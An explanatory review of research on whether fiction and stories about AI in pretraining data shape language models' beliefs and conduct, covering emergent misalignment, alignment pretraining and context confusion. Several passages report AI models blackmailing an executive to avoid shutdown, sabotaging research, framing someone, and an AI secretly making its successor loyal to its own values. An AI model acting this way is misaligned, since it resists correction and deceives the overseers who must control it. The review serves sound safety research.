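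Later tests mostly concerned colour, because it is easy to check. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, so text can make other colours look more typical than they are. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models' colour associations were on average 5 to 6 percent further from the truth than word counts were. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, 2022) examined the same question in much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and found that they could overcome the bias in text.

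Models seem to have more trouble with events than with colours. *Event knowledge in large language models* reports that models reliably gave impossible events a lower probability than possible ones, but were less good at telling unlikely events from likely ones. Impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, almost never appear in print, so a model has few examples that could mislead it. Unlikely events often do appear, and the researchers suggest that this leads models to predict them as often as likely ones.

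These models are all at least four years old, and the larger ones did better on colour, so current models may have improved on events too. Apparently no one has published a test of whether they overestimate how common murder, fraud or betrayal is. A current assistant can probably recite the American homicide rate from an encyclopedia, but that doesn't show what it expects when nobody mentions statistics. Researchers would also have to give a base model neutral openings, such as the first lines of an ordinary diary, and count how often these events occur in the continuations. Even an excess of murders would not show that novels were the cause, since letters and news also overrepresent violent death.

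### The missing experiment

To settle the matter, researchers would have to pretrain the same large model twice, once with fiction and once without, and test both versions on norms. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Developers have tested how adding or removing books changes benchmark scores, and other researchers have varied the stories about AI in a model's training data, but neither kind of study measures what a model learns from ordinary fiction about how people treat each other.

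Researchers already have the materials to train one model with fiction and a second with much less. Olmo 3's corpus is open, and the classifier that Wettig and colleagues built can pick out most of the creative writing in web text. It would miss some stories, and plot summaries and famous quotations would remain, so the second model's training data would still contain some fiction. If researchers replaced the removed fiction with tutorials and academic papers, any difference between the two models might be due to the loss of narrative in general. A third model, trained with memoirs and reported news in place of the fiction, would separate the effect of invented stories from that of true ones.

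The tests would have to measure each meaning of learning a norm separately. Each model could estimate how often people return lost wallets, judge someone who keeps one, and continue Mara's scene a few hundred times. After identical post-training, each could also be tested as an assistant that comes across a stranger's bank details. Running all this on a large model would be expensive, but a first step would cost very little because Roland and So already have two models that differ only in whether a quarter of their text came from novels. The moral direction that Schramowski and colleagues found in BERT could be measured in both.

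## Whether models keep stories apart from beliefs and conduct

A language model could learn that thieves prosper in novels without predicting that they prosper elsewhere, because its predictions depend on the preceding text. The fourth premise of the case for curation is that norms from stories carry over into an assistant's conduct. This requires the separation to fail, and experiments suggest that it sometimes does. Models rarely treat famous fiction as fact, but labelling a document as false does little to stop them from treating its plausible claims as true. Text about villains seldom changes an assistant's behavior unless the text resembles the assistant's own work, and most assistants play villains poorly even when asked.

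### Predicting from context

Suppose that people who find a wallet keep the money in 60 percent of such scenes in novels and in 5 percent of them in other text. Suppose also that novels make up 20 percent of a corpus, and that lost wallets are equally common in both kinds of text. These numbers are invented, but they give an overall rate:

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16

A model that ignored context would predict 16 percent everywhere and be wrong about both kinds of text. Training therefore pushes it to predict 60 percent when it recognizes a novel and 5 percent when it recognizes something else. Often the context leaves some doubt. If w is the probability that the text is a novel, the best prediction is

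p(keeps the money) = w × 0.60 + (1 − w) × 0.05

Mara's scene opens with a named woman who is behind on her rent and riding a night bus. If such an opening is ten times as common in novels as in other text, w rises from 0.20 to 2 / (2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.71, and the prediction is 44 percent. If a request to tidy a shared folder is twenty times as common outside novels as in them, w falls to about 0.01, and the prediction is just under 6 percent. A well-trained neural network should produce similar numbers, though it doesn't carry out this calculation.

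If models recognized novels perfectly, deleting every novel would reduce the overall rate from 16 to 5 percent without changing any prediction about other text. Novels would then affect an assistant's conduct only if its tasks looked somewhat like scenes from a novel. Many tasks do. For example, an assistant working through a company's email reads about named people with motives, rivals and deadlines. In at least one safety test, a model treated the situation as a dramatic story.

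### Telling real things from invented ones

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Qwen3-14B, an open model, gave Harry Potter a 1 percent chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, which makes artificial humans in *Blade Runner*, a 3 percent chance. Ordinary training had evidently taught it that these well-known names are fictional.

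Researchers can also find related distinctions inside models. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes six ways to tell from a model's internal activity whether a name belongs to something real or fake, one of which uses a single neuron. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that models often represent how plausible an event is in a form that a simple classifier can detect. Neither signal would be much help with realistic fiction. Some of the six methods respond to unfamiliar names, but a fictional name can be as familiar as Harry Potter. The plausibility signal wouldn't single out an ordinary event, such as a woman pocketing cash on a bus. The six methods also can't show whether the model uses the distinction between real and fake when it acts.

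Further training can make a model worse at telling fiction from reality. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers generate thousands of articles, reports and other documents that treat an invented fact as true, then train a model on them. Nutter and colleagues used this method to give models new habits, such as promoting themselves. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, but after training on them, Qwen3-14B assigned a 55 percent probability to his being real.

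The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they trained the base model and then added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. In the other, they put the same short tag at the start of every document. The table shows the average probability that Qwen3-14B gave to fictional or made-up things being real.

| Training | Well-known fiction | Made-up names |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant trained directly, no tag | 51.7% | 58.8% |
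| Assistant trained directly, with tag | 25.7% | 27.7% |
| Changes transferred from base model, no tag | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Changes transferred from base model, with tag | 16.0% | 9.7% |

The tag contained no information about truth. It may have worked because the model could learn that documents with this opening mention strange companies, so training had less effect on its beliefs about companies in general. A chapter heading or "Once upon a time" might do the same for a story. The tag also made the models show the intended habits less strongly.

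Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a prompt that stated the fact. They then put new false facts in the prompt and asked simple questions about them. Before training, 9 percent of answers used the fact without citing the prompt, compared with 86 percent after training on ten thousand facts. The model still kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, while models trained on one false fact without a prompt lost that ability. A model can therefore treat a claim as true in one context without losing its general sense of what is real.

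Like a human reader, though, a model that knows Mara is invented could still learn from her story what people do with wallets.

### Labels and pretending

*Believe It or Not* counts a model as believing a claim if the model uses it in related tasks, defends it when challenged and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. Disclaimers weakened belief only in egregious falsehoods. One of the more conspicuous labels, which described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", worked no better than a sober warning. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents also made no difference.

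An instruction to pretend worked much better. In *Believe It or Not*, researchers trained a model on conversations that began by listing the false facts, saying they were false, and telling the model to act as if they were true. When the researchers removed this instruction after training, the model didn't believe the facts. With documents, the same approach weakened belief but didn't fully prevent it. The researchers suggest that the instruction leads the model to associate what it learns with a role it is playing, rather than with the character that normally answers questions.

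If that explanation is right, fiction might be safer than a false news report, because a novel's narrator and characters are also roles. A model trained on *Lolita* could attribute Humbert's excuses to Humbert. But a novel contains no instruction to pretend, and none of the labels in these experiments identified a document as a story. Models may also be more likely to absorb norms than odd facts. The claim that most people would keep a lost wallet is false but plausible, like the claims that models absorbed despite the disclaimers. The experiments tested only factual claims, so this remains a guess.

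### A false fact in a coherent world

Believing a story and behaving worse because of it are separate effects, and in one experiment one increased as the other decreased. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) chose twelve facts that the model Qwen3.6-27B already knew, including the result of the Brexit referendum. They had the model write false answers to everyday questions about each fact, following one of two instructions. The first told it to answer as though, for example, Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. The second described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. The researchers then trained copies of the model on the answers without the instructions.

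Both kinds of copy repeated the falsehood. To see whether they also believed it, the researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads from a model's internal activity how true a statement seems to the model. They calculated

surviving belief in the truth = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) ÷ spread of scores on unrelated prompts

A positive score means that the model still represents the truth as truer than the falsehood it repeats. Most of the copies trained on answers from the coherent world scored below zero, so they had largely accepted the false fact. On questions unrelated to the fact, they gave fewer harmful answers than their counterparts for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the copies trained on answers from the first instruction, the correlation between remaining belief in the truth and harmful answers was 0.96.

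Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from training a model to assert claims it still represents as false. They found the same pattern in mathematics, where the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent as the solutions in the training data became more wrong.

This doesn't show that fiction is harmless. The training text was a set of questions and answers that presented the coherent world, an alternative history, as true, with no sign that it was invented. The closest parallel in fiction is a realistic novel with nothing to mark it as fiction. A model that took such a novel for fact might become badly informed about people without becoming malicious. The experiment gives more reason to worry about training an assistant to repeat a novel's claims in its own voice while it still internally represents them as false.

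### Villains in documents and in conversations

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that narrow training can change a model's conduct broadly. After they fine-tuned a model on a few thousand examples of insecure code, it advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on a library of novels about murderers might seem to carry a much greater risk of the same effect.

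Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of the effect. They trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and the models then gave harmful answers to 17 to 35 percent of open-ended questions. The researchers identified features, or patterns of internal activity, that this training had strengthened. Artificially strengthening one of these features made an otherwise well-behaved model give harmful answers 62 percent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the features, and found recurring narratives about villains and domination. The documents came from an open corpus because the models' own training data is not public.

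This suggests that stories about villains could make an assistant misbehave, but the researchers could not fully demonstrate it. Fine-tuning models on the documents themselves did not reliably make them misbehave, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The conversational format or the machine-written phrasing could explain the difference. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly reports that human-written data caused broad misbehaviour only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or training had made it slightly incoherent.

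Who seems to be speaking in the training text may also matter. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on answers written in an evil character caused strong, consistent misbehaviour, while training on incorrect advice caused almost none. The second result conflicts with the 17 to 35 percent that Vetter and colleagues found after training on harmful advice, so the size of the effect depends on the models and the data. In both studies, though, the text that caused misbehaviour presented the bad answers as the assistant's own, whereas in a novel someone other than the assistant is speaking.

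### When good behaviour carries over to the wrong place

Training text can also lead models to give harmful answers when nothing in the text is wrong. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on behaviour that was appropriate in its own context, then asked them questions in a context where the same behaviour would be harmful. For example, they trained models to recommend keeping and sharing research data, then asked them what an app should do with its users' personal data. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of harmful answers among the four models.

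| Training text | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data or code | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Animals leaping off cliffs, soldiers in combat | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The training text in the last row is the closest to fiction because it described dangerous acts without recommending them. It also had the weakest effect, particularly on the two Llama models, which already gave many unsafe answers before training.

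Before training, the models represented the two sets of questions similarly, probably because the questions had a similar structure. Training then shifted both representations in the same direction. When the researchers made the representations less similar during training, harmful answers became much less common in most cases. In the wallet calculation, the model behaves as if w were high when it should be close to zero. Rewording the questions weakened the effect somewhat but didn't remove it, so shared vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

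Adding general safety examples to the training data did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one. For privacy, however, 50 examples of good answers about users' data were enough to return the rate to its starting level. A developer could use this remedy only after working out which contexts the model was likely to confuse.

Bakman and colleagues did not test fiction, and they wrote the test questions to resemble the training text, so their rates show what can happen rather than what usually happens. They found a milder version of the effect with an existing dataset, which includes questions such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. Training on 391 examples of this kind made models more willing to say which group of job applicants to avoid.

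The hero of a thriller may be right to read a kidnapper's messages without permission, and a model trained on the story could learn to do the same when a worried manager asks about an employee. A filter for bad conduct would probably let the thriller through, because nothing in it endorses spying on staff.

### Assistants that write weak villains

If fiction's norms passed freely into assistants, assistants should at least be good at writing scoundrels. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models of the time play 800 characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Other language models then looked for departures from the character and graded each from 1 to 5:

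score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of grades) − 0.1 × (highest grade) + 0.15 × (turns of dialogue)

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

The models scored 0.59 lower on villains than on paragons, roughly the deduction for one more minor lapse per character, so they were worse at villains but not hopeless. They struggled most with deceitful and manipulative characters, often replacing scheming with crude aggression. Most of the drop occurs between flawed characters and egoists. Mara, who acts from self-interest without malice, is therefore close to the kind of character that assistants already play badly.

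Yi and colleagues attribute models' trouble playing villains to safety training, but they did not compare assistants with their base models. Villains might be harder to play than other characters. Training data may also contain fewer of them, since villains made up 2.6 percent of the 54,591 portrayals in the dataset the researchers drew their characters from.

Assistants also tend to avoid serious conflict in stories they make up. *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories that one model wrote from one basic prompt. In most of them, the protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organizing community events. The stories show little influence from novels in which one character in nine is murdered each year. By contrast, a system from Elkins's earlier experiments told sexual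 jokes and invited people to smoke weed.

Elkins lists safety training as one possible cause, along with changes in training data and the limited settings of chat interfaces. The same model can write very different fiction depending on how people use it, so a bland default doesn't mean it has lost what it learned from darker books. The features that Vetter and colleagues strengthened were still present in models after post-training, and a small amount of bad data was enough to bring them out. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, it also took only 200 harmless examples to reverse the damage from training on insecure code.

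### Which stories are most likely to carry over

Bad behaviour is more likely to carry over to tasks that are close to the training text. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far test questions were from harmful training data in the base model's internal representations. Questions closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

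The effect of a text also depends on how the model is supposed to use it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in a prompt led susceptible models to misbehave more broadly when the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue than when it presented them as evidence to consult. Writing the next chapter of a crime novel (continuing it) is probably riskier than summarizing the novel (consulting it) if the conversation later turns to real decisions.

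Models should therefore be best at keeping a story apart from their own beliefs and conduct when both its setting and its form are far from an assistant's work, as in a story about a poisoning in a country house. They are most likely to fail when a character does roughly what an assistant does, in dialogue that could pass for a chat. The *Story Imprinting* experiment fits this pattern, because the character who turned malicious was a helper giving advice.

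If this is right, murder, the wrongdoing that fiction is best known for exaggerating, is among the least likely to affect how an assistant behaves. Stories about advisers who flatter their clients, clerks who hide mistakes and employees who read other people's letters are more likely to cause trouble, and nobody has counted how common these stories are.

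## How stories about AI affect the way models behave

Researchers can change how a model behaves in tests of AI conduct by changing what its training text says about AI. The most direct evidence that narrative data in pretraining can have this effect is an experiment in which adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the share of bad choices from 45 to 9 percent. However, only some of those documents were fiction, and other teams have found much weaker effects in larger models and more realistic tests.

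AI is the best-tested subject because the model and the fictional characters share a label. Companies usually tell an assistant that it is an AI, and novelists use the same word for a ship's computer that turns on its crew. A model can learn that passengers on night buses pocket lost money without predicting that an assistant would, because the assistant's instructions don't call it a passenger. But if a model has learned that AIs deceive the people who run them, an instruction beginning "You are an AI" gives it a reason to predict deception. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment (a misaligned AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend). *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a suggestion by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that the problem may get far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because existing text portrays such AIs much more negatively.

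There is also a practical reason. A developer can find most text about AI with a list of keywords, but can't find most text about betrayal that way.

### Fifteen million documents about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, mostly from web pages. The first version trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team used keywords to remove nearly all discussion of AI from that text. The third trained on the ordinary text plus documents, written by language models, about AIs behaving badly, and the fourth on the ordinary text plus similar documents about AIs behaving well. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

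The test has 4,174 questions, each of which puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers it two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that question from a passage in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AIs deceive their developers. For each of 2,671 questions, the team generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents explain why the AI took one action and rejected the other. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

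The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The last column gives results after post-training, with an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. In that column, the last-minute rows come from extra versions of the model that received the documents only in the final 1 percent of pretraining.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
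|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad-AI documents added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good-AI documents added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The documents about AIs behaving well had a large effect even on the textbook questions, and most of that effect remained after post-training. The documents about AIs behaving badly had a small effect when the team spread them throughout training, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty of similar material. They had a much larger effect when the team added them at the end of training.

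After post-training, the model that had trained on documents about AIs behaving badly throughout chose the bad action less often than the model that had never trained on them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to target in post-training. Whatever the reason, a developer couldn't have predicted the finished assistant's behaviour from the base model's.

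Other results make the fall to 9 percent less impressive. Olmo 2, an ordinary open model of about the same size, scored 8 percent on the same questions after its own post-training, without any of these documents. The good documents also didn't prevent emergent misalignment. After further training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all four versions gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The models were too weak for tests in which an AI carries out a long task, so the scores only show which of two listed actions a model picks, not what it would do with access to someone's email.

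### How much of this was fiction

The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film synopses. Tice and colleagues don't report the share of each. Only the science fiction and the synopses are presented as fiction. In one science fiction passage, an AI that has escaped human control considers seizing power but decides to reflect on its purpose first. A typical news article reports an experiment at "NovaAI Safety Lab" as if it had happened. Most of the documents are narrative data, since they tell what an AI did and why, but many are closer to fabricated reporting than to fiction.

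The team also tested two sets of stories separately. One contained 5,219 out-of-copyright works rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. The other contained nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special marker. Models trained on either set chose the bad action far more often than models trained on the main documents. The second set did help somewhat when the prompt identified the model as the being in the stories, which supports the idea that a shared description matters.

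Tice and colleagues offer several explanations. Stories devote many words to scenery, plot and other characters, and the AI is often not the protagonist. The main documents also describe the same high-stakes dilemmas as the test, while nothing in *Huckleberry Finn* resembles designing a successor. A small model may be unable to apply what it learns from such stories to those dilemmas. The fall from 45 to 9 percent is therefore weak evidence about novels, but good evidence that pretraining text can influence how a model expects an AI to act.

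### Blackmail and stories about a better AI

The best evidence that stories themselves affect models comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants. It had found that models from several developers sometimes committed blackmail in an invented scenario. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes one version, set at a company called Summit Bridge. An AI that monitors the company's email discovers that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and is about to shut the AI down. Claude Opus 4 was among the models that used the affair to blackmail him. Related tests gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

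In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of chats, while the tests had the model read email and take actions on its own. They think the model treated the prompt in this unfamiliar setting as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story would act.

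When researchers changed the AI's name in a sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the name Claude.

The team then had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The stories totaled 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels. They were clearly fictional and didn't target the situations in the tests. The researchers trained a base model on the stories and then on general chats, and trained a comparison model only on the chats. Training on the stories significantly reduced misconduct in the tests.

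A second set of about 12,000 stories, totaling 30 million tokens, describes the AI character's thinking in more detail, including how it makes decisions, sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Many of the stories depict only a hard conversation with a user. When the team added them to its earlier documents, blackmail and other misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The best reported combination, a large set of documents about the constitution together with positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

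It is unclear why stories worked here after failing for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models were much more capable, and its stories focused on the AI's own decisions instead of giving it a supporting role. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features matter. They believe the portrayal of psychological health helped, but say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. They don't report a comparison with equally good stories about kind people.

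The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. The team trained three of four versions of a smaller Claude model on constitutional documents, then rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. Those three kept their advantage, and their behaviour continued to improve. But the description of this experiment mentions only constitutional documents, so it doesn't show how long the effect of stories alone would last.

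### What other researchers found

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tried to extend the work of Tice and colleagues to a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial model from 2025. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the good-AI documents, another on 230,000 of the bad-AI documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

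On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The differences mostly disappeared in other tests. In five of seven chat tests, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved about as well as the copy trained on documents about well-behaved ones, and in another it behaved better. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests that involved carrying out tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suspects that documents of either kind make AI failures stand out more to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

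The blackmail test was the only test in which the copy trained on good-AI documents did better than the copy trained on bad-AI documents. Even there, the bad-AI copy did better than the copy trained on no extra documents. If models simply learned treachery from stories about treacherous AIs, the bad-AI copy should have done worse.

Later training can also easily override what models learn from such documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about either clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules or clerks who pick the cheapest crew. Each model then practised on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

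When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the practice assignments, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. The rate fell to 13 percent, even though the model had trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

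The charter documents had some influence on whether models followed rules that the worked examples never demonstrated. The largest model followed two such rules 53 percent of the time after training on the documents, compared with 19 percent without them. But when the team trained another model with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, the documents' advantage shrank from 34 percentage points to 8.

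These findings fit Anthropic's explanation better than they may seem. In both cases, documents about AI mattered most where later training hadn't settled what the right behaviour was. The findings differ on how much contrary training is needed to erase the effect, and neither OpenAI nor Baines and colleagues tested Anthropic's stories. Baines and colleagues also cite other work from 2026 with mixed results, including a study in which documents about an AI's constitution helped in several settings, but less when models had to resist active pressure. The evidence also isn't wholly independent, because David Africa worked on both *Alignment Pretraining* and the stress tests.

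### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

Anthropic publicly attributed the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The headline of Ars Technica's report, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), went further by naming science fiction, and The Next Web's headline did much the same. Kutasov and colleagues more cautiously write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction, and they attribute the blackmail itself largely to the gap in safety training. Silicon Canals, a news site, correctly notes that the research never isolated science fiction as the cause.

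Isolating the effect of science fiction would mean removing it from a corpus, retraining the model and running the blackmail test again. No one has published this experiment. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest, and it chose fewer bad actions. But the filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text, more than the share of all creative writing in any of the corpora that Wettig and colleagues measured. It discarded any page that mentioned OpenAI or used the word "transformer", as well as pages that mentioned a robot alongside a word such as "dangerous". Technical terms such as "machine learning" triggered it more than HAL 9000 did. It also removed a news report about a public discussion of military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University.

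Much of the text about AIs that scheme and cheat is nonfiction by safety researchers. If such text makes models behave worse, a research paper on deceptive AI could do as much harm as a novel.

Remedies that contained no stories worked as well as the good stories or better, so the stories' success doesn't establish what caused the misconduct. The table gives Anthropic's results for several kinds of extra training. The first three rows show average misconduct across the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. The last row shows blackmail alone in a different experiment, so the rows are not all directly comparable.

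| Extra training | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | 22% | about 3% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma | 22% | about 1% |
| Constitutional documents and positive stories | 65% | 19% |

Training on the advice chats worked with only 3 million tokens, but that doesn't prove that a shortage of advice caused the blackmail. For the same reason, the success of training on good stories doesn't prove that bad stories caused it.

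The effect of the AI's name is somewhat better evidence, since it suggests that the model drew on something other than its safety training, but that influence could have had many sources. The prompt itself supplied a motive and a means. In one transcript, the model reasoned that its goal was to serve American interests, that a shutdown would stop it from doing so, and that threatening Kyle was the most effective response. It called this "an ethical gray area". A model might reach that conclusion from the goal in its instructions, without drawing on fictional AIs like HAL 9000.

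A model might also have learned about survival from stories about people. Grosse and colleagues traced which training documents had most influenced an answer in which an assistant said it didn't want to be shut down. According to *Story Imprinting*, one of the most influential was about a human struggling to survive in a desert. Many stories in fiction and history are about cornered people who use a secret to save themselves, and filtering out stories about robots would not remove them from the training data.

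It is still plausible that science fiction contributed to the blackmail. Tice and colleagues showed that documents about bad AIs can make a base model choose worse actions, especially late in training, and science fiction is an obvious source of such documents. But the evidence so far doesn't show whether science fiction contributed, or how much.

Writers have less reason to worry that their own stories will add to the problem. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, argues that one more story would have a negligible effect. About 5 billion tokens of documents about bad AIs, spread through training, raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points. If the effect were proportional to the amount of text, a novel of 100,000 tokens would raise it by about one ten-thousandth of a point. However, we can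 infer little from this about the combined effect of everything already in the corpus.

### From stories about AI to stories about people

None of the experiments on AI documents tested ordinary stories about people. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt identifies the model as an AI, so the model can answer by predicting what AIs usually do. That is close to a descriptive norm for AIs as a group. Mara's story could affect an assistant only if the model treated her as a guide to how an AI behaves at work.

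*Story Imprinting* gives the best reason to think that models can pick up traits from fictional characters. In preliminary experiments, replacing stories about humans with stories about AIs did not make the assistant significantly more likely to pick up traits. A character's manner and role mattered more. The researchers trained a model on stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters started talking about crows. They also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant later adopted the helpful character's habit in about half of conversations and the dismissive character's in about a tenth.

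Assistants also picked up attitudes that no character stated. In one set of stories, helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they disliked the work. An assistant trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16 percent of the time. The figure was 66 percent when the helpers' body language suggested enjoyment and 43 percent when it suggested neither.

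The closest test of an injunctive norm involved characters who argued about whether to prioritise future generations or people alive today. When the characters who favoured future generations had connections to elite universities, such as an old Yale sweatshirt, and their opponents had connections to less prestigious ones, 55 percent of the assistant's answers favoured future generations. When the researchers assigned the universities at random, 28 percent did. The assistant had apparently adopted a moral position from human characters, and more readily from the ones it resembled.

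Far less carried over when the researchers trained a base model on similar stories mixed with ordinary pretraining text. Tice and colleagues' results also suggest that what models learn from such text can be narrow. Training on their documents about AIs in high-stakes dilemmas made little difference to base models' scores on broad traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, even though the personality test addressed the model as an AI.

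The method of *Alignment Pretraining* could measure how much it matters that a character is described as an AI, as the assistant is. Researchers would write two sets of documents about the same dilemmas, differing only in whether the character is an AI or a human employee, then train a model on each set and give both models the same test. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models cost about $35,000. If the human employees influenced the assistant nearly as much as the AIs did, ordinary fiction about offices, banks and households would matter far more than stories about rogue computers, because there is so much more of it.

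## Whether narrative training data should be curated

Adding well-chosen text would probably do more to improve an assistant's behavior than removing fiction. In two experiments, models trained on little or no harmful text were harder to correct or complied more readily with harmful requests. Removing books has also lowered scores on question-answering tests. But these experiments concern abuse, dangerous requests and books of all kinds, so the fifth premise of the case for curation, that it would help without unacceptable drawbacks, remains largely untested for novels.

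### Six options

Suppose a corpus contains a crime novel in which Mara keeps the money from the wallet and never regrets it. A developer has six options.

| Option | What would happen to the novel |
|---|---|
| Leave fiction as it is | It stays, at whatever share the general filters give it |
| Remove fiction | It goes, but reviews, plot summaries and quotations from it probably remain |
| Reduce its weight | The model trains on it less often, or on fewer novels like it |
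| Label it | It stays, with a marker showing that it is fiction |
| Rewrite passages | The narrator condemns Mara, or she returns the wallet |
| Add chosen stories | It stays, and the model also trains on stories in which people return wallets |

General-purpose filters change which fiction a model is trained on, so choosing not to curate fiction specifically isn't neutral. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed duplicates, sensitive personal data and sexual content from the pretraining text, then separately trained the model to follow safety principles. A filter for sexual content would remove erotica and probably some romance but leave most murder mysteries in. A developer who uses one is already curating fiction, though not by how stories treat theft or deception.

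### What fiction does to test scores

The most direct evidence comes from Norway, where the government wanted to know how to compensate authors whose work trains language models. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text that excluded publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers. They then trained copies of it further, each on a different collection, and tested them on 28 tasks. Newspapers raised the average score by 6.37 percent and nonfiction books by 3.22 percent. Fiction was the only addition that lowered the score, by 1.40 percent, but it made the model's writing more varied.

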